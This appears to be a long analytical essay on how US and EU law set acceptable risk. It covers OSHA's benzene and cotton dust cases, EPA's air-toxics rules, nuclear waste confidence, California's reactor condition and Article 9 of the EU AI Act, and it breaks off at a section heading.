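HSE also uses the figure of 1 in 1,000 for workers, but as an annual risk, so a worker who spent 45 years at that level would have a greater than 4% chance of being killed. HSE uses its figure as the level above which work should not normally continue, whereas OSHA may begin to regulate once a risk exceeds its figure.

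OSHA had warned that such a burden would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens replied that OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could lean towards overprotection, so long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions. It could also require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit and tighten the limit if the results were bad. OSHA did not regulate benzene again until September 1987, so workers waited nine more years for the same 1 ppm limit.

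Two of the justices who voted with Stevens would have gone further. Justice Powell thought that a standard was not "feasible" if it called for spending "wholly disproportionate" to the expected benefits, which is close to the British test of gross disproportion. Justice Rehnquist would have struck down this part of the Act for substances with no known safe level. He argued that Congress had told OSHA to make workplaces as safe as feasible without saying where between complete safety and none it should set the standard.

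### Feasible does not mean worth the cost

The Supreme Court answered Powell's point the following year, in a case about cotton dust. Workers who breathe the dust can develop byssinosis, or "brown lung", which begins with a tight chest on Mondays and can permanently disable them. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers had its most disabling form. OSHA's 1978 standard would cost the industry an estimated $656.5 million, and the industry argued that OSHA had to show that the benefits justified the cost.

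In *Cotton Dust* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the Occupational Safety and Health Act did not require the agency to weigh costs against benefits when setting limits on toxic substances. Justice Brennan wrote that "feasible" in the Act means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already balanced costs against benefits when it chose the word. Congress had placed workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. An agency that used its own cost-benefit analysis to set a limit weaker than the strictest feasible one would be disobeying the Act.

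The same standard also shows that a feasibility duty can leave considerable harm in place. OSHA limited dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre where mills made yarn, and accepted that some workers would still fall ill at that level. A union had asked for 100, which OSHA rejected as beyond the industry's technological capabilities. For weaving, OSHA found that engineering controls might not work "even with massive expenditures", and partly for this reason set the limit at 750. A weaver could therefore lawfully breathe nearly four times as much dust as a spinner. The difference reflected the state of ventilation engineering rather than any greater resistance to dust among weavers.

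The standard still helped cut the share of textile workers with serious respiratory disease from about 20% to about 1%. Some of the improvement came from new machinery that mill owners were installing anyway, which made the air cleaner and production faster.

After these two cases, OSHA must establish that a risk is significant and then reduce it as far as the industry can manage. It never asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

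### The argument over the feasibility principle

The law professor David Driesen defends this arrangement in *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection* (2005). He argues that who bears a cost matters as well as how large it is. When a factory spends heavily on ventilation, its shareholders and customers each lose a little money, but without that spending a few workers lose their health or their lives. Closing the factory, however, does concentrated harm to the people who lose their jobs. He therefore thinks it reasonable to demand the strictest protection available and relax it only to avoid widespread closures. The principle also spares regulators from putting a monetary value on illnesses they can't count reliably.

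Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner reply in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010) that the feasibility principle leads to both too much regulation and too little. If a prosperous industry could spend $1 billion to prevent a single death and still survive, the principle favours the expense, even though the same money could save many more people elsewhere. Now suppose that a small industry worth $50 million kills 100 people a year and no control would reduce the deaths. The benefits of closing it would far exceed the costs, but the principle forbids a standard that would do so. Masur and Posner accept that unemployment is a real cost, but they would weigh it with the other costs instead of letting it decide the matter.

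The significant-risk requirement stops OSHA from regulating a trivial danger merely because industry can afford the controls, which weakens their first objection but not their second. Driesen could reply that few industries are as useless and deadly as the one in the example, and that cost-benefit analysts would struggle to identify them when the deaths are uncertain. That is a fair defence of the feasibility principle for ordinary factory hazards. But Driesen would be conceding that the principle cannot deal with an activity that ought to stop, and an agency facing one needs some other power.

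One alternative to the feasibility principle is Keating's "safe level" standards, which are set without regard to cost. Another is Masur and Posner's cost-benefit analysis, which would sometimes close an industry that the feasibility principle protects, but only if someone can estimate the harm.

### The limits on emissions

EPA dealt with the same gas but far more people. It estimated that 4.6 million lived around the plants. Without controls, it expected between fewer than one and 20 of them to develop cancer for each year of exposure. The range was wide because cancer can appear 20 years after exposure and there were no data on the effects of low doses.

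Section 112 of the Clean Air Act told EPA to limit hazardous pollutants to the level that in its judgement provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". In 1975 EPA thought this could require zero emissions of a pollutant with no known safe dose, since only zero would be completely safe. EPA rejected that reading because it could close the whole industry to remove "a risk to health that is of unknown dimensions".

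The other interpretation was that companies should cut emissions to the lowest level achievable with the best available technology. EPA would apply it where a complete ban would cause widespread closures whose cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit of removing the remaining risk. EPA adopted this interpretation, and its 1976 standard was expected to cut emissions by 95%. By EPA's figures, that would leave up to one cancer a year.

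The Environmental Defense Fund sued, arguing that the Act did not allow EPA to consider cost or technology. EPA settled by proposing stricter limits in 1977, with zero emissions as an eventual goal. It then took no final action for more than seven years. In January 1985 it withdrew the proposal, saying that some of the measures cost too much and that no technology had been shown to do consistently better than the existing standard. Another environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), sued EPA.

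### The court's two steps

Eleven judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case together and decided it in July 1987. In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Bork (1987) wrote for all eleven and rejected both sides' readings of the Act.

NRDC argued that section 112 was only about health, so EPA had to prohibit emissions altogether if it could not identify a harmless level. Bork replied that engineers use a margin of safety because they are uncertain, so Congress could not have meant uncertainty to remove all of EPA's discretion. He cited *Benzene* for the point that "safe" does not mean free of risk.

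The history of the Act also counted against NRDC. An earlier Senate bill would have prohibited any emission of a hazardous pollutant unless evidence at a hearing showed it was not harmful. Congress dropped this proof condition. Bork thought it inconceivable that Congress had then imposed much the same rule without anybody mentioning it. Apart from mercury, every pollutant EPA had listed or planned to list was a carcinogen with no known threshold. According to EPA, a zero limit for all such pollutants would have ended steelmaking, oil refining, most metal smelting, and coal and nuclear power generation.

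Bork did not deny that section 112 could close a plant. A summary Senator Muskie presented to the Senate in 1970 said that a plant might have to close if no control techniques existed, but it did not say that a plant had to close whenever the science was uncertain.

The court also rejected EPA's position. In three decisions about vinyl chloride, EPA had never stated whether the remaining risk was safe. It had assumed that the best available technology would provide an ample margin of safety, whatever risk that technology left.

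At the hearing, a judge asked EPA's lawyer about a hypothetical pollutant known to cause certain harm at 100 ppm. The lawyer said that EPA could set the limit at 99 ppm if that was the lowest feasible level and the cost of going lower was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Bork pointed out that people would almost certainly be harmed at 99 ppm too. The lawyer's answer left no doubt that EPA had substituted feasibility for health.

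He held that EPA must instead proceed in this order:

1. Decide what level of emissions is "safe", meaning that the risk to health is acceptable. EPA may not consider cost or technological feasibility "under any circumstances" at this stage. If it cannot find an acceptable risk at any level, it must set the limit at zero.
2. Decide how much further to go in order to provide an ample margin. EPA may now consider cost and feasibility, and may set the limit at the lowest level that technology can achieve.

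Suppose the best available controls leave a plant's nearest neighbours with a 1-in-1,000 lifetime risk of cancer, and EPA considers anything above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. Under the 1976 approach, the plant could keep running if closing the industry would cost too much. Under Bork's approach, the plant would have to cut the risk tenfold or shut down. If the controls left a risk of only 1 in 50,000, the plant would pass Bork's first step, and EPA could then consider cost in deciding whether to require further reductions.

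The first step doesn't require certainty. EPA has to make "an expert judgment" about which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live", where people drive cars and breathe city air. Bork also warned against reading too much into estimates of low-dose risk. Scientists often take the cancer rate at high doses and draw a straight line down to zero. That line shows some risk at every dose above zero "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because of any knowledge". He treated this uncertainty as a reason to add a margin in the second step.

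Uncertainty about whether a safe threshold exists does not by itself require a zero limit, but the limit is zero if EPA's experts are too uncertain to call any level acceptable. The outcome therefore depends on how willing the experts are to make a judgement on thin evidence. The court did not resolve this difficulty, and Bork left the method of judgement to EPA.

Even so, the default is the reverse of the one in *Benzene*. If OSHA cannot show that a risk is significant, it may not tighten the limit and the exposure continues, whereas if EPA cannot find that a risk is acceptable, the emissions must stop. If nothing were known about a chemical, the first rule would therefore favour the employer and the second would favour the neighbours. The defaults differ even though Congress passed both laws in the same year and both courts accepted that "safe" allows some risk.

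### One in ten thousand

EPA now had to say how much cancer risk was acceptable, which it had never explicitly done before. Marchant and Danzeisen (1989), in *"Acceptable" Risk for Hazardous Air Pollutants*, describe four methods it put forward in proposed rules for benzene and radioactive pollutants. One was to judge each case separately. Another was to cap the expected cancers in the whole population at one a year. The last two capped the risk to any individual, at either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Industry and environmentalists disagreed sharply about the methods because the choice would govern every later decision under section 112.

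In its final benzene rule of September 1989, EPA combined elements of these. It would first ordinarily treat a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 as the highest acceptable for the person most exposed, assuming that person lives for 70 years where the plant's emissions are most concentrated. It would then try to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

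The ceiling is a presumption, and EPA can accept a somewhat higher figure or reject a lower one after considering how many people are at risk, what other illnesses the pollutant causes and how good the evidence is. Spread over 70 years, the ceiling is about 1 in 700,000 a year, which is still much stricter than HSE's limit for the public of 1 in 10,000 a year.

The old vinyl chloride figures can be roughly compared with this ceiling. Twenty cancers a year among 4.6 million people is a lifetime risk of about 1 in 3,300 for the average neighbour, and a 95% reduction would lower it to about 1 in 66,000. So the 1976 standard might have passed the first step for the average person, even on EPA's most pessimistic estimate. People living closest to the plants would have faced a higher risk, which might still have been above the ceiling. EPA lost in court because it never did the assessment, though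 the result might not have counted against the standard.

### Technology first, risk second

In practice, putting health first led EPA to regulate very little. By 1986 it had listed only eight hazardous air pollutants under a 1970 law. Each listing took years of argument about how dangerous the pollutant was, and EPA was reluctant to start when the answer might require it to close an industry.

Congress rewrote section 112 in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants itself and required EPA to start with technology-based standards for each type of plant. For existing plants in a large category, these must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. A company can't argue that such a standard is impossible to meet, because some of its competitors already meet it. EPA can set the standard without knowing how many cancers it will prevent.

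Within eight years of setting each of these standards, EPA must examine the risk that remains. If the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, EPA must consider whether an ample margin of safety requires stricter limits. Congress preserved the approach of the 1989 benzene rule for these reviews, so EPA still cannot consider cost when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Environmentalists later argued that the law required EPA to bring everyone's risk below 1 in a million. The appeals court in Washington disagreed in 2008 and let EPA keep its range between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

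This arrangement gets the easy reductions quickly and leaves the hard question about acceptable risk for later. As a result, people may breathe an unacceptable amount of a pollutant for eight years or more before EPA addresses that question. For a new and poorly understood danger, this delay could matter more than how strict the eventual limit is.

Closures remain hard to find. PVC plants stayed in business under both agencies. Environmental Law Reporter mentions that EPA cancelled its registration of aerosols containing vinyl chloride, but spray can makers could use a different propellant. HSE's bans also applied where substitutes were available.

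### Ethylene oxide and the presidential exemptions

The most recent test of the system concerns ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise about half of the medical devices used in the United States and to make other products, including antifreeze. In 2016 EPA concluded that it was a much more potent carcinogen than scientists had thought. Plants that had complied with every standard turned out to be exposing some of their neighbours to risks far above 1 in 10,000, even though nothing about the plants had changed. An activity that once met a limit on risk can exceed it when the science improves, whereas a technology standard would not have required these plants to change until better equipment became available.

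In the spring of 2024, EPA issued one rule for almost 90 commercial sterilisation plants, which aimed to cut their ethylene oxide emissions by more than 90%, and another for about 200 chemical plants. The American Chemistry Council's *Snapshot Anticipated Regulatory Burden Facing the Chemical Sector* attributes to EPA annual cost estimates of about $88 million for the first rule and $130 million for the second. EPA expected controls to bring the risks down to an acceptable level, so it did not have to decide whether to close a plant that supplied hospitals with sterile equipment.

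Section 112 contains an exception that had attracted little attention until then. The president may exempt a plant from any standard for up to two years, and may renew the exemption, after finding that the technology needed to comply is not available and that the exemption is in the interests of national security.

President Trump used this power several times in 2025. In April he exempted dozens of coal-fired power stations from stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals. In July he exempted around 40 sterilisation plants and a large group of chemical plants from the 2024 rules. He declared that the necessary technology did not exist in a commercially viable form, although EPA had concluded a year earlier that it did.

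Each exemption runs for two years past the plant's original compliance deadline. The first deadlines under the ethylene oxide rules fell in 2026, so exempt plants have until 2028 to meet those requirements, unless a court or a president ends the exemptions sooner. Environmental and community groups have challenged exemptions in court, arguing that the technology is available and that some plants already use it. EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider both rules, and if it weakens them, the plants may never have to meet the 2024 limits.

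The president's two findings concern technology and national security, and he can make both without considering how many people will get cancer. A plant can therefore keep operating at a level of risk that EPA has judged unacceptable, because the president has decided that it cannot feasibly do better. EPA itself made this argument from feasibility in 1987, and the court rejected it. The vinyl chloride manufacturers made a similar claim in 1974, but they had to defend it at public hearings and against a record of 4,000 pages. Section 112 does not require the president to hold a hearing before he grants an exemption.

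## Nuclear power without a proven way to dispose of its waste

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear reactors until the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of their waste permanently. Congress had dropped this kind of proof requirement from the Clean Air Act of 1970. Federal regulators also knew that no method of permanent disposal was in use, but they kept licensing reactors because they expected one to be ready in time.

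The waste is mainly spent fuel. According to *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., fuel rods stop producing energy efficiently after four to six years in a reactor. The spent rods emit enough radiation to kill a person nearby within minutes, and they stay radioactive for thousands of years. Operators cool them in deep pools of water and can later move them into steel and concrete casks. Experts agree that the fuel should eventually go into a geologic repository, deep underground. The United States has never opened one for spent fuel from power stations.

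### Licensing on "reasonable confidence"

In the 1970s the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. NRDC asked the NRC to determine whether nuclear waste could be permanently disposed of without undue risk to the public, and to grant no more operating licences until it had determined that this was possible. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to license a reactor if that would be "inimical" to public health and safety. NRDC argued that a reactor could not be safe if nobody knew how to dispose of its waste.

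The NRC refused in June 1977. Before licensing a reactor, it checked that the operator could store the fuel safely for the time being. It saw no need for proof of permanent disposal, so long as it could be "reasonably confident" that safe disposal would be possible when needed. It said it would stop licensing reactors if it lost this confidence. Its confidence was based largely on a federal programme that aimed to have a repository operating by 1985.

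The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the refusal in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). Congress had known since hearings in 1959 that no permanent solution existed, yet it let licensing continue. When campaigners urged it in 1973 and 1974 to halt licensing until the problem was solved, it only told the nuclear agency to give waste a higher priority. The judges also pointed out that no commercial reactor would be running if regulators had always read the Act as NRDC did. These are good reasons to think Congress had not made licensing conditional on a proven disposal method, but they have no bearing on whether disposal would work.

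NRDC also argued that nobody would have the full incentive to build a repository on time unless reactor licences depended on it. The judges replied that this was an argument for Congress to consider.

The issue returned to court within a year, because some reactors were running out of room for spent fuel. Their designers had expected operators to send it away for reprocessing, which extracts reusable uranium and plutonium. But President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977 because he was concerned that the plutonium could help spread nuclear weapons. The pool at Vermont Yankee held 600 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), and the plant would have had to close in August 1978. The two reactors at Prairie Island in Minnesota shared a pool for 198 assemblies and would have had to close by the spring of 1979. The NRC let the operators pack the assemblies more tightly, which raised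 the capacities to 2,000 and 687.

Opponents feared that the two plants would become permanent waste dumps. The NRC's appeal board answered them by relying on the 1977 statement of confidence, although one commissioner, Bradford, objected that the statement had never been tested in an evidentiary hearing. In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit told the NRC to examine whether there was reasonable assurance that the fuel could go elsewhere by 2007–09, when the plants' licences would expire, and, if not, whether it could stay safely at the plants.

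The court recognised that the answer could "never rise above a prediction". It let the plants keep using the larger pools in the meantime, because cancelling the permissions would effectively have shut the plants down.

### The waste confidence findings

The NRC answered in 1984 with its Waste Confidence Decision. It found reasonable assurance that disposal in a mined repository was technically feasible, that at least one repository would be available by 2007–09, and that fuel could remain safely in storage for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expired. It also found reasonable assurance that operators would manage the waste safely until a repository was available, and that extra storage would be available if needed. The NRC applied these findings to every reactor, so opponents could not reopen the question each time an operator applied for a licence.

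The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) records how the findings changed.

| Year | When a repository would be available | How long fuel could stay in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–09 | At least 30 years after the licence expired |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years after the licence, including any renewal |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years after the licence, including any renewal |
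| 2014 | No date, and possibly never | Studied for 60 years, for a further 100, and indefinitely |

In 2008 the Department of Energy applied to build a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It withdrew the application in 2010, after a change of president, and that December the NRC removed the date from its finding.

In 1977 the NRC said it would stop licensing reactors if it lost confidence that their waste could be disposed of safely, which resembled a requirement for proof. But the NRC judged its own confidence, and whenever its forecast date for a repository became implausible, it issued a later one. In its defence, years of experience with pools and casks had given it some evidence that waiting was safe, and the date of a repository matters less if the fuel can be stored safely until then. This supports longer storage, but it does not make permanent disposal any more likely.

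### The ruling of 2012 and the two-year pause

New York, three other states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 findings, and the D.C. Circuit struck them down in June 2012. The court relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it.

Chief Judge Sentelle wrote that an agency must consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It may skip considering how bad the harm would be only if the harm is so unlikely as to be "remote and speculative". Reasonable assurance that a repository would open was "a far cry" from a finding that the chance of it never opening was that small. The NRC had never studied what would happen if no repository opened, and apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

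The court found similar gaps in the NRC's case for storing fuel at the plants for 60 years. The NRC had reasoned that leaks from the pools would be harmless because past leaks had done little damage. Sentelle wrote that those leaks might have been harmless because of conditions at those sites, "or even sheer luck". The NRC had also concluded that a fire in a pool was very unlikely, without examining what such a fire would do.

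In August 2012 the NRC announced, in *In the Matter of Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Project, LLC*, that it would issue no licence that depended on the rejected findings until it had dealt with the ruling. Its staff kept reviewing applications. In a press release, the groups that had asked for the pause counted at least 19 final decisions on hold, including nine on licences to build and operate new reactors and eight on renewals (*All Nuclear Reactor Construction & Operating Licenses in US Frozen*, Watershed Sentinel, 2012).

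The pause did not close any reactor. Indian Point 2, near New York City, kept running after its licence expired in September 2013, because federal rules let a plant continue while the NRC considers a renewal application filed on time. The pause also did not clearly delay much construction. The campaigners said in their own press release that poor economics and cheaper fuels had already held back most of the new projects.

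The NRC ended the pause in 2014, after completing a study of what would happen if fuel stayed in storage for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for 100 years beyond that, or indefinitely. This satisfied the court, although the NRC was no closer to having a repository, because the environmental statute only requires an agency to understand the consequences before it acts. The stated purpose of the new rule was "to preserve the efficiency of the NRC's licensing process".

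Four states and other challengers sued again and lost in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). Sentelle, again writing for the D.C. Circuit, accepted the study as thorough even though it did not always assume the worst. The study's earthquake data covered about 70% of reactor sites, and the NRC conceded that an accident could do more harm where more people lived nearby. The challengers said the NRC should have considered ceasing to license reactors, but the court held that the NRC could leave that option to its review of each application. The NRC therefore considers refusing a license one reactor at a time, using storage findings that opponents normally cannot challenge in those reviews.

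### California's condition

California's legislature passed its law in 1976, shortly before voters rejected a stricter anti-nuclear measure by about two to one. *Section 25524.2* of the California Public Resources Code bars the state from certifying a new nuclear power station, or allowing land to be used for one, until its energy commission finds that "there exists a demonstrated technology or means" for disposing of high-level waste and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission must report the finding to the legislature, which can reject it. The section does not require an open repository with room for the new plant's waste.

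In January 1978 the commission concluded that it could not make the finding, and it has not made it since. The NRC had declared itself reasonably confident seven months earlier. Both had much the same evidence, and the NRC did not claim that anyone had demonstrated permanent disposal. They reached opposite results because the NRC was willing to rely on a forecast and California's law did not allow its commission to do so.

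Two utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, argued that the state law was invalid because federal law reserves the regulation of nuclear safety to the NRC. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a state may not halt nuclear construction because it considers reactors unsafe. But states had always decided whether they needed a power station and whether it was worth the money, and Congress had left them that authority.

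California said its law protected against unreliable and expensive electricity. If utilities had nowhere to send their spent fuel, they might face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down. Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island had nearly shut down for this reason. The Supreme Court accepted California's explanation and declined to investigate whether legislators had really been worried about safety. Two justices would have gone further and allowed a state to refuse new reactors on safety grounds.

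*California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the unanimous decision surprised many observers, since the court had otherwise consistently deferred to the NRC. Under the ruling, the condition stands only as an economic measure, so a state that gave radiation as its reason for the same rule would probably lose.

### What the condition stopped

The clearest candidate is Sundesert, a plant that San Diego Gas & Electric planned to build near Blythe. The company abandoned it in 1978, after the energy commission failed to make the finding and legislators declined to exempt the project.

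It is much harder to show that the condition kept California from building reactors after that. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, even in states without such a condition. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, construction costs had risen sharply, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made the public and investors more wary. Six days after the Supreme Court's decision, the New York Times published an article headlined "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban" (cited in *States in Energy Regulation*, 1983). When a utility in Georgia finally built two new reactors, they cost more than twice the original estimate and started about seven years late. Californian utilities might well have avoided nuclear power even if the state had allowed it.

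The condition may matter more now that companies want to build small modular reactors, which they would make largely in factories. California legislators have proposed exempting these reactors, for instance in Assembly Bill 305 of 2025. As of April 2026 the bar was still in force, with exceptions only for Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, two plants already under way in 1976.

Diablo Canyon's two reactors and the two exempt ones at San Onofre opened in the 1980s and produced the kind of waste the law addressed. San Onofre's owners closed it for good in 2013 because tubes in its new steam generators had worn out early. Diablo Canyon's owner had agreed to close it by 2025, but in 2022 the legislature voted to let it run until 2030. Neither decision depended on whether anyone could dispose of the waste. In 2011 campaigners proposed a ballot initiative that would have stopped both plants from generating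 electricity until the commission made the finding, but it never became law.

Exempting these plants greatly reduced the losses the law would cause. Their owners had already spent heavily on them, and customers would come to depend on their power. Refusing a plant that nobody had started lost the state only prospective benefits. The D.C. Circuit made a similar allowance in 1979, when it left the larger pools in use. In both cases the authorities were unwilling to shut existing plants for lack of proof.

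California's condition kept the state from adding to its spent fuel at new sites, if any utility would otherwise have built there, but it did not produce a repository. NRDC had predicted that linking licences to disposal would give the industry a reason to solve the problem. California's fifty years with such a link does not disprove that prediction, because one state had little influence over a federal programme, particularly when utilities could build elsewhere and existing plants could keep running. A national condition, which nobody tried, would have put far more pressure on Congress and the industry.

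The harm done by the law is equally uncertain. If it prevented reactors that would have been built and run well, Californians lost decades of electricity with very low carbon emissions and probably burned more gas instead. If the reactors would not have been built anyway for economic reasons, the law did very little harm.

### Whether it is a ban in disguise

The Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026) calls the law a ban and argues that it "must go". Calling it a ban is partly justified, because no applicant can satisfy the condition. Even if a company designed a much safer reactor, paid for its own storage and answered every technical question, the state would still have to refuse it. Only the federal government can approve a disposal technology, and it abandoned Yucca Mountain after a change of president. Operators have kept spent fuel in pools and casks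 for decades. Finland has built a deep repository for its own fuel, but California's commission could not rely on it without US federal approval.

A defender could reply that this law, unlike a ban, specifies what would lift it. The requirement also concerns a real problem. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit reported that the country's spent fuel might reach 150,000 metric tons by 2050, with no site in prospect. If political opposition can block a repository for decades, a plan that depends on one is unreliable, even if engineers could build it. California's economic argument also proved partly right. The federal government has paid utilities billions of dollars in damages for breaking its contracts to collect their fuel, though taxpayers nationwide bore that cost rather than the customers the law was supposed to protect.

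The critics are right that the law has worked as a ban in practice. But their strongest objection is to who must supply the proof. A condition that let a developer present its own evidence of safe disposal to an independent body would be just as demanding, but the developer could work to meet it.

### A condition without a number

Suppose experts put the chance that a repository will open in time at 80%. The NRC might call that reasonable assurance and license a reactor. Under the 2012 ruling, it would also have to study what would happen if the repository failed to open, but it could still grant the licence. California's commission would have to refuse even at 95%, because a forecast, however good, would not meet its requirement for a demonstration.

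A proof condition can be applied even when nobody can measure the risk. To apply a limit like EPA's 1 in 10,000, regulators would have needed to estimate how much radiation might escape over thousands of years from a repository that had no site and no design, and the result would have depended mostly on their assumptions. The commission only had to establish whether anyone had demonstrated a disposal method and whether the federal government had approved it, and in 1978 nobody could seriously claim that either had happened.

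The condition is crude for the same reason. It applies equally to small and large unresolved dangers, however good the temporary storage is. It would also stop restricting anything once the commission made the finding, because the section sets no limit on the risk that an approved method might leave.

Somebody would also have to decide what counts as "demonstrated", and the same problem would arise if the law required AI developers to demonstrate alignment. If engineers buried a few canisters, monitored them for ten years and detected no leaks, one commissioner might accept that as a demonstration. Another might object that ten years without a leak is weak evidence about waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years.

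## Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

California had a state commission decide whether anyone had demonstrated a safe way to dispose of nuclear waste. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also makes the sale of some products depend on a safety finding, but it usually leaves that finding to the company that wants to sell them.

The Act regulates AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways that harm them, and leaves most other uses almost unregulated. "High-risk" systems fall between these. They include software for grading exams, sorting job applications, scoring people's credit and balancing electricity grids, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must identify the system's risks, reduce them and keep reviewing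 them throughout its life.

### What Article 9 requires

The main requirements are in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9* (text current to July 2026). The provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development" and, where appropriate, add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give information to the organisations that use the system and, if necessary, train them. These measures must leave a residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, that "is judged to be acceptable".

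The Act does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider does, because the Act gives it the duty to manage risk and lets it certify its own compliance for most high-risk uses. National authorities can check afterwards. If they find that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they can make the provider correct or withdraw it, even if the system complies with the Act.

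Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells software that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. The software wrongly sends 20 in every 10,000 seriously ill patients to the back of the queue. An extra automatic check would lower this to 12, and nobody knows of any other improvement. The check is technically feasible, so the company has to include it. It must then judge whether 12 is acceptable. The company has a good argument that it is if experienced nurses make the same mistake with 15 patients in 10,000, but a much weaker one if they make it with only five. However, Article 9 does not require this comparison or any other, and a rival company could decide that 20 was acceptable.

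Paragraph 8 requires providers to test a system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The company in the example might set a threshold of 15 mistakes in 10,000. Because it must do so before testing, it cannot choose a threshold to fit the results, but it still chooses the number.

### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then drew up competing amendments. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares them. Under all three versions, providers had to judge the residual risk acceptable. The versions differed on how far providers had to reduce the risk first and what providers could take into account.

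| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction of risk | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Residual risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Weighed against safety measures | Not mentioned |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved "when relevant" | Not mentioned |

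The Commission's version also required providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", including as reflected in technical standards. The final Act moved this duty to Article 8, which covers all the requirements for high-risk systems.

The Council wanted to limit Article 9 to the risks "most likely to occur", which would have left out rare disasters. The final text instead covers "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". But paragraph 3 keeps another of the Council's restrictions, so Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information.

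Read literally, paragraph 3 could exempt some risks from the acceptability test. If no design change or warning could reasonably reduce a risk, that risk would fall outside Article 9, and the provider would never have to judge it acceptable. Yet a limit matters most for such risks. A court could avoid this result through paragraph 5, which covers the "overall residual risk" and provides for risks that cannot be eliminated. It could also hold that a clear warning nearly always mitigates a risk to some extent. No court has decided the question, since Article 9 does not yet apply.

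### The case against "as far as possible"

Fraser and Bello y Villarino, both legal scholars, argued during the negotiations that the Commission's phrase was unworkable because a provider would never know when it had done enough. It could always add another safety measure, and AI systems can develop risks that nobody predicted. The Commission had taken the phrase from the medical device regulation but left out the definition that lets device makers stop when a further measure would harm the benefit-risk ratio. Fraser and Bello y Villarino inferred that the Commission intended the strict reading it had defended in the dispute over ISO 14971, under which cost does not limit the duty to reduce risk.

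They used that dispute as evidence that companies forbidden to consider cost will still consider it and hide the calculation. Some consultants had advised device makers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. If AI providers did the same, outsiders could not examine their real reasons for not reducing risk further, which would do little to make AI more trustworthy.

They also expected providers to stop reducing risk once they reached the "state of the art". In the device industry, that term seems to mean little more than current good practice, and in AI, good practice would largely mean whatever the big technology companies do. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. Under a rule tied to industry practice, competition between a few companies could lower the legal standard for everyone.

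Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore preferred Parliament's "reasonably", which they explained through the law of negligence. A court deciding whether someone took reasonable care considers how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths but destroy most of the value of driving. They argue that the most useful AI systems may also be among the most dangerous, because people use them for decisions about medical treatment, loans or justice. Making such a system too expensive to sell can therefore harm the public.

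In their view, reasonableness can also require keeping a system off the market if its remaining risk is intolerable in relation to its benefits, however well the provider has managed that risk. They would also give risk more weight than cost. As a compromise, they suggested the British standard of gross disproportion, which requires more spending as the risk grows. They thought this suited AI because some of its dangers are improbable but very grave.

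The strongest objection is that, under Article 9, a company would weigh these factors itself before releasing its product, using its own estimates, and would save money by resolving every doubt in its own favour. In a negligence case, a judge with no stake in the outcome weighs them after somebody has been hurt. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this objection is strong, and answer that regulators should issue guidance, affected people should have a say, and uncertainty should count in favour of caution. These safeguards are sensible, but Article 9 as adopted contains none of them.

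Manufacturers still sell medical devices in Europe under the 2017 regulation, so the negotiators could instead have made the Commission's phrase more workable by copying that regulation's definition of it into the AI Act.

### Reading the final text as a British duty

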